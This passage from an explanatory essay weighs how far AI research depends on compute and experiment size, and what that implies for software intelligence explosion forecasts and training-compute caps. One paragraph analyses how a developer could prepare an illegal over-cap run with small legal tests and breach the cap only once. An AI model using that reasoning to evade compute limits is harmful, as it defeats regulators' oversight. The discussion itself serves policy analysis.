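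In the invented case above, suppose the ratio of research compute to training compute fell tenfold instead of staying constant. Chip prices, wages and the growth of the largest run are the same as before.

| | Ratio constant | Ratio falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute per researcher | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |
| Near-frontier experiments per researcher | Unchanged | A tenth as many |
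| σ with raw compute | 2 | 1 |
| σ with near-frontier experiments | 0 | 1 |

Both versions now give an elasticity of 1, the boundary between complements and substitutes, so the unobserved ratio alone could explain the disagreement. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the ratio also differs between companies.

Critics also pointed out that the dataset's figures for training compute are far too low. They imply that OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute in 2024, when it reportedly spent at least $1 billion. This could bias the estimate of σ if the error grew or shrank over time, but not if the figures were too low by the same factor every year.

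Whitfill and Wu suggest one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were right, they argue, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimated elasticity, yet the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. This evidence is weaker because they calculated research compute from training compute instead of measuring it separately. Any errors in training compute therefore appear on both sides of the equation and could move the estimate even if the raw-compute version were correct.

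The raw-compute result is also sensitive to the choice of data and assumptions. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just below the boundary. Assuming that better algorithms double the value of each unit of research compute every eight months also gives 0.89. Under that assumption, the effective price of compute falls faster than chip prices do, so the same purchases imply a weaker response to price.

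An elasticity of 0.89 technically makes labour and compute complements, but with equal weights the ceiling on research pace from adding labour alone is about 325 times today's pace. That ceiling would hardly matter early in an acceleration. An elasticity near zero would prevent any large speed-up from labour alone, so it matters how far below 1 the value is.

### Did near-frontier experiments become scarcer?

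In the Forethought note, Davidson offers historical evidence against the idea that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck on algorithmic progress. He argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly over ten years. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it didn't.

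A commenter replied that each developer could have kept its experiments in proportion to its models. If OpenAI's spending on a model rose from $1 million to $100 million, it could still run 500 experiments at 1/1,000 of full size, for half the model's cost, as long as its experiment budget also grew a hundredfold. The commenter conceded that the world as a whole might be running fewer such experiments, and that companies now share less of what they learn.

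Davidson answered that, as far as he could tell, developers had increased the size of their largest runs faster than their supply of compute. He said the largest runs around 2015 would have used far less than 10% of OpenAI's compute, which was no longer true. He added that he wasn't confident about this.

The 2024 figures from the previous section don't settle the dispute. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute outside the final runs could have paid for more than 1,000 experiments at 1% of GPT-4.5's size, so it was not short of near-frontier experiments. In earlier years it may have been able to afford many more experiments at the same fraction of its largest run, but no estimate for those years seems to exist.

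Even if Davidson is right about the decline, it rules out only strong complementarity. In an exchange about the note, he guessed that effective research labour had grown about tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. Suppose the number of near-frontier experiments fell to a quarter over the same period. With equal weights, total research input would have changed as follows:

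| Assumption | Research input after the decade (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 0.25 |
| ρ = −0.4 | 0.85 |
| ρ = −0.2 | 1.1 |
| ρ = 0 | 1.6 |

With perfect complements, research input would have fallen by three quarters, which would be hard to reconcile with steady progress. At ρ = −0.4 it would have fallen by only 15%, too little to detect in the data on algorithmic progress. If ideas also become harder to find, steady progress needs a growing research input, which would favour the bottom two rows. But that depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find, and the historical data don't separate this from the effect of scarcer experiments.

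The claim that progress didn't slow is also uncertain. The confidence interval around Anson Ho's updated estimate of the yearly gain is wide enough to allow for a large slowdown. Because scale-dependent algorithms improve efficiency more in bigger runs, measured efficiency could also have kept rising steadily while researchers made fewer discoveries.

Davidson's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt an elasticity near zero, but the commenter's reply still holds for individual companies. If each company kept its ratio, its near-frontier experiments never became scarcer, so we can't tell from steady progress whether it needed them. The two accounts also can't both be consistent with the 1:3 assumption. If Davidson is right that companies' largest runs outgrew their research compute, the ratio fell, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate for near-frontier experiments is probably too low.

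His other reply to the sceptics, which doesn't depend on this history, is that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments at all if they can extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of full size, which means a rising x. The small experiments behind the Transformer and Muon support this for discovering methods. The support is weaker for adopting them, since Moonshot and DeepSeek tested most new methods within two orders of magnitude of the final run.

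### How much would less compute slow progress?

Another approach is to ask researchers how much their work would slow down with less compute. Their answers are easiest to compare as exponents. For example, if the pace of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.5, cutting compute to a tenth reduces the pace to 10^−0.5, or about 32%, of what it was.

The estimate behind AI 2027 started with two informal polls. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that most respondents did less compute-intensive work than researchers at frontier companies, so they assumed a larger slowdown than the respondents reported. Greenblatt separately guessed that having a fifth of the compute would roughly halve the pace of progress.

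| Source | Change in compute | Pace of research | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll, 185 people | 10 times more | 1.2 to 2 times | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Poll of six AI safety researchers | 10 times more | 1.18 times | 0.07 |
| Same six researchers | 10 times less | 0.6 times | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment | 10 times less | 0.4 times | 0.40 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's extrapolation | 30 times less | 0.22 times | 0.45 |
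| Greenblatt | 5 times less | About 0.5 times | 0.43 |

The exponent of about 0.43 that people quote from the AI 2027 survey therefore comes more from the adjustment than from the answers, which give 0.30 at most. The adjustment is reasonable, but six people and an online poll are too little evidence to show how large it should be. Greenblatt's figure isn't independent confirmation, because he checked his guess against the same survey.

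Greenblatt expects a cut in compute to slow progress more once AI systems do all the research, because it would also reduce the number of AI researchers a company could run. He guesses that progress would be about 3.5 times slower with a fifth of the compute. The simple production function treats labour and compute as separate inputs, but in a fully automated laboratory some of the compute serves as labour.

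Ho and Whitfill inferred a higher exponent from spending. If companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs in competitive markets, compute's share of the research budget should equal its exponent. They put that share at 59% to 75% for OpenAI and used 0.67. With that exponent, having a fifth of the compute would cut the pace to about a third. But companies may not choose the cheapest mix. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50% and doubling its chips would raise it by 18%, although the company spends more on chips. If that guess is right, spending is a poor guide to the exponent, and the same problem affects Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

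All these exponents describe the effect of compute near today's mix of inputs. In the CES formula that is α, the weight of compute, and they don't reveal ρ. The ceiling depends heavily on both:

| Weight of compute (α) | Basis | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | Adjusted survey, Greenblatt | 68× | 8.2× |
| 0.50 | Equal weights | 32× | 5.7× |
| 0.67 | Spending share | 7.6× | 2.8× |

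The ceilings of 32 and 6 depend partly on assuming equal weights, which Davidson uses as a rough approximation. At ρ = −0.2, varying only the weights across plausible values changes the ceiling by a factor of nine.

### Replacing assumptions with experiments

A commentator for Epoch AI says the real question is how much experiment compute matters, not whether it does. In an essay for the institute, Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data will add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements each finds, and testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

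Randomizing compute alone would measure its exponent, but estimating σ would also require varying labour. Suppose some teams have ten times as many effective researchers as others, and half the teams of each size get ten times as much compute. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, the extra compute makes both small and large teams 3.2 times as fast. If ρ is −0.4 instead, it makes the small teams 2.5 times as fast and the large ones 4.1 times as fast, because labour constrains the large teams less.

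Such a trial still wouldn't measure x, because a team can spend the same budget on a few large runs or many small ones. The experimenters could give two groups equal total compute but limit the largest run to 1/100 of a target size for one group and 1/10,000 for the other, then train each group's chosen recipe at the target size. If both recipes did equally well, the smaller experiments would have been informative enough for that task.

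Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an innovation works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have. An academic group could instead measure how well people extrapolate from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, a gap of four orders of magnitude, but it would have to assume that extrapolating from 10^22 to 10^26 is about as hard.

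## What does the gap mean for forecasts of AI progress?

If AI systems take over AI research, research labour could grow a hundredfold or more while the supply of chips grows far more slowly. How much faster algorithms would then improve depends partly on how small experiments can be and still be informative. Josephson calls the transfer of improvements from small models to large ones a key crux in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. Most forecasters assume an answer, often without stating the assumption.

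### What smaller experiments could add

The production function from the previous section gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, and with labour L and the number of useful experiments K both measured relative to today, the pace of research is:

Y = [0.5K^(−0.2) + 0.5L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

Suppose labour grows a hundredfold and the number of useful experiments stays the same. Since 100^(−0.2) is about 0.398, the sum in brackets is 0.5 + 0.199 = 0.699, and the pace is 6.0 times today's.

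Suppose the extra labour also lets researchers learn as much from experiments a tenth the size. The same chips can then run ten times as many experiments, so K is 10. The sum falls to 0.315 + 0.199 = 0.514, and the pace rises to 28 times today's.

| ρ | 100× labour, experiments unchanged | 100× labour, experiments ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.9× | 24× |
| −0.2 | 6.0× | 28× |
| 0 | 10× | 32× |

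In this example, the size of a useful experiment matters more than ρ, though ρ has received most of the attention. Across the rows, the speed-up varies by a factor of 2.6 if experiments stay the same size and by a factor of only 1.3 if they shrink.

The functional form and the equal weights are assumptions, though, and nobody has observed AI research with a hundred times the labour. The "equally informative" condition is also demanding. If the gain's slope is uncertain by 0.1 per order of magnitude, as in the earlier ladder example, widening the gap from two orders to three raises the uncertainty in the final gain from a factor of 1.6 to 2. To keep it at 1.6, the AI researchers would have to reduce the uncertainty in the slope by about a third.

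### Forethought's two forecasts

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that whether such an explosion happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI systems do the research, better software means more research effort. If r is above 1, this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Progress slows if r is below 1.

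Eth and Davidson estimate from historical data that r is about 1 to 4. They lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because researchers had more compute every year in the period the data cover. They put r towards the bottom of the lower range if progress requires large experiments.

In their simplified model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 0.5, the low end of the range, the next three take two, four and eight months. If r is 2, the high end, each takes 29% less time than the last, and software would improve without bound in about three and a half months if there were no physical limits.

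Eth and Davidson suggest two ways around a shortage of compute. AI researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, although OpenAI did so with a fixed training recipe. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a system like GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that level. But a developer that uses better algorithms to train more capable models, rather than to shrink its final runs, still needs as many FLOP as before for a test at 1% of full size.

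Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the size of the explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They suppose that each researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and that compute stays constant. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

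Their model does not include experiment size. They set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, which removes the ceiling on how much progress extra labour can produce. In effect, they assume that researchers can always make up for scarce experiments, by learning from smaller ones or in some other way.

In one of Davidson and Houlden's methods, the estimate of the initial speed-up depends heavily on the elasticity. They discount the 30-fold rise in the number of researchers to about 7.7-fold to account for duplicated work. Multiplying by the 30-fold rise in speed gives 231 times the labour, which produces a speed-up of 15 with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights. The same labour gives 7.5 with ρ = −0.2 and 4.3 with ρ = −0.4. They use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, so their initial speed-up already allows for a moderate bottleneck.

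Experiment size affects their estimate of r. They reduce it from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. They don't reduce it further because they think the most important experiments use about as much compute as a frontier run, and the number of such experiments hasn't risen even as compute has grown. This reasoning is consistent with an elasticity of 1 only if labour can replace near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity between labour and near-frontier experiments to be close to zero, though their estimate is unreliable.

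### The slow corporations argument

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three hypothetical companies without using a production function. The companies have the same total compute, 10 million H100s running for a year, but very different amounts of labour. The last row of the table follows from the paper's figures.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
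|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | No better than today's median | As at a leading company | All world-class |
| H100-years per year of one person's work | About 600,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. They argue that anyone who accepts this should expect a similar speedup, of at least 10 times, from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times.

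Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why the two jumps might differ. One is that NormalCorp may have a balanced mix of labour and compute, like a farm with the right amounts of land and water. A hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest, but a hundred times as much would barely improve it. They doubt that today's mix is special, because compute has already grown enormously without becoming useless. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that researchers at human speed would not help much.

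They accept that an analysis of how labour and compute relate in absolute terms could break the symmetry, and comparing experiment sizes is one such analysis. They suppose training the AI researchers took about 10^28 FLOP. At 40% utilization, NormalCorp's compute gives each person about 3×10^25 FLOP a year, enough for one test at 1/300 the size of that training run. In AutomatedCorp, a year of one researcher's work comes with only about 10^22 FLOP, nearly six orders of magnitude less than the training run.

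Even if AutomatedCorp's researchers pooled their compute, they could run only about 1,000 tests at 1% of full size. Greenblatt and Lifland reply in part that better algorithms would by then let experiments run on little compute, and that a model about as good as GPT-4 might take 5×10^22 FLOP to train. That is still 5.3 orders of magnitude below 10^28 FLOP. They don't say that such small experiments are enough, but most of AutomatedCorp's researchers wouldn't have the compute for larger ones.

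### Two more recent models

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point. In the model, coding labour and experiment compute are slight complements, with a median ρ of about −0.16, and compute has diminishing returns, so a tenfold increase in compute counts as a 4.5-fold increase.

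The model doesn't divide compute by the size of a frontier run, so it implicitly fixes the number of FLOP that a useful experiment takes. It also includes "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. An ability to learn from ever smaller fractions of a frontier run would most naturally count as taste.

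*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. It multiplies three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much a model's capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much a more capable model adds to research effort. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

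Cunningham and colleagues take the first quantity to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point gain on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They calculate a recent value of about 9% from a period in which the index rose 16 points and Anthropic's staff came to report a fourfold gain in productivity. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the productivity gain per point is rising.

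Cunningham and colleagues take no position on experiment size in this calculation. They list compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck and say it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as training compute grows. They assume that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, though they cite Gundlach and colleagues for rates of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. If algorithms improved by only 1.5× a year once compute stopped growing, and nothing else in the calculation changed, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 42%.

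Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who both work at the AI evaluation organization METR, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Small experiments alone wouldn't guarantee rapid AI progress, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents tried to make training faster in the NanoGPT speedrun contest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per attempt. A run in that contest takes minutes, so a need for large experiments can't have held the agents back.

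### What past gains imply if compute stops growing

According to Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms, the historical record could move a forecast in either direction. The note estimates gains from 2017 to 2025 of 21,400-fold with growing compute and 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. These estimates suggest that, if the future resembles the past, algorithms will improve about half as fast once compute stops growing.

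These figures are based on an early version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, who have since roughly halved their total for 2023. If the 21,400 were also halved, the faster doubling time would only increase from 6.7 to 7.2 months, so the contrast would probably remain. A proper update would also have to recalculate the 155.

The note's slowdown is close to one Forethought had already applied to r in its paper on the size of the explosion. Davidson and Houlden reduced r from 3 to 1.7 because researchers with fixed hardware can no longer make the easy improvements that appear at each new scale. They based this correction on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 9 months by one method and every 16 months by another that held capability fixed. They then reduced r by another 30%, to 1.2, for diminishing returns as software approaches its limits. The table repeats their steps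 with figures for language models instead of image recognition.

| Evidence for the fixed-compute correction | Slowdown | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition: doubling in 16 months, not 9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Forethought's note: doubling in 13.2 months, not 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Rates cited by Cunningham and colleagues: 1.5× a year, not 2.5× | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Progress accelerates in the first two rows and slows in the third. All three values are well inside Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6, so they differ little compared with the overall uncertainty. But the median forecast of an explosion depends on a correction that nobody has measured well. The second row's value may also be too high, because it includes the switch to Transformers, and another advance of that size may not come.

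The argument for raising a forecast is that the past may be a poor guide. Each new scale of compute may make different algorithms worthwhile, and those that become useful at 10^32 FLOP could be more numerous or more powerful than those known today. Forethought supports this mainly with analogies. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. The argument also applies mainly to an explosion that starts after compute has grown a great deal, because with today's chips researchers have only the algorithms that work at today's scale.

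Cunningham and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected large runs. If the stock of chips were fixed, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, the 155-fold gain understates what a deliberate search at 10^18 FLOP could have found.

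### If compute growth slows

The gap also matters if people still do much of the research and compute keeps growing. If compute for research and for final training runs grows at the same rate, a developer can run the same number of tests at 1/100 of full size each year, and a growing number at any fixed size.

Greenblatt and Lifland expect compute growth to slow by around 2030, because sustaining it would require extreme investment and devoting a growing share of the world's chip-making capacity to AI chips. They expect algorithmic progress to slow as well.

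How much progress slows depends on the gap. Suppose a developer has research compute equal to five final runs, and its total compute only doubles over the next year. If its final run also doubles, the developer can still run 500 tests, each at 1/100 of the final run's compute. If competition leads it to make the final run four times larger instead, the remaining compute equals only two final runs, or 200 tests.

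If developers can't safely adopt a method without testing it at 1/100 of frontier scale (a small last-test gap), algorithmic progress should slow when final runs leave less compute for tests in this way. With ρ = −0.2, equal weights and no change in labour, the pace would fall by 38%. Extra labour would make up for only part of the compute shortage unless it also made smaller tests reliable.

If tests at 1/10,000 of frontier scale are enough (a large last-test gap), the developer can still run 20,000 of them, probably more than it has good ideas for. Algorithmic progress should then depend mostly on the number and skill of the developer's researchers, and continue at nearly the same pace.

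Measured progress would slow in either case, because some of it comes from using old algorithms in bigger training runs. In the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a Transformer's gain over an LSTM rises by about 87% a year when training compute grows fivefold a year, but by only 31% a year when compute doubles annually.

### Limits on training compute

Some proposals for slowing AI development would cap the size of the largest training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year, which would gradually make the cap less effective. They therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms. Forethought argues that the threefold rate is partly a result of growing compute, so a cap would stay effective for longer than the drafters assume and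 the case for restricting research is weaker.

Grok 4's training compute is 500 times the proposed cap. The time until a run under the cap could match such a model depends on the rate of improvement:

| Fall in compute needed | Time to gain a factor of 500 |
|---|---|
| 3× a year | 5.7 years |
| Half every 13 months | 9.7 years |
| 1.5× a year | 15 years |

The two slower rates come from far smaller runs than 10^24 FLOP, so they are only a rough guide.

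Researchers could still find many algorithms under such a cap. The experiments behind all eight methods in the earlier table, from AdamW to multi-token prediction, used less than 10^24 FLOP each. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would fit even under a cap at GPT-2's training compute, by his count. The Chinchilla rule has no visible advantage at 10^19 FLOP but an advantage of about 18-fold at 10^24, so it would have been much harder to find under a cap at 10^19 but not under one at 10^24. Researchers would miss methods that become useful only above the cap, unless they could predict this from smaller experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that compute-constrained researchers would have no incentive to look for such methods and no way to validate them.

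Large developers could easily test new methods at the full size allowed under the cap. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, so OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute budget would pay for about 5,000 such runs. The last-test gap could therefore shrink to zero, and progress within the cap could be faster than the table suggests. Limiting the number of experiments would require a cap on total research compute as well as on the size of single runs.

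Confirming that a new algorithm works is much harder for runs above the cap. A test at 1/100 of the scale of a Grok 4-sized run takes 5×10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. A developer that needed such tests for an illegal run would have to break the cap several times before the main run, which would give inspectors more chances to notice. If tests at 1/10,000 are enough, the developer could prepare the whole training recipe legally and break the cap only once.

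The opposite policy is to let training runs grow while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought gives the example of AI 2040, a proposal under which the largest runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. It argues that larger runs would make scale-dependent algorithms too obvious to miss. If a method only matched existing ones at 10^26 FLOP, but its advantage grew as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, it would be about 200 times as efficient as them at 10^32. The argument depends on such methods remaining to be found, and the Transformer is the only architecture whose advantage is known to have grown that fast.
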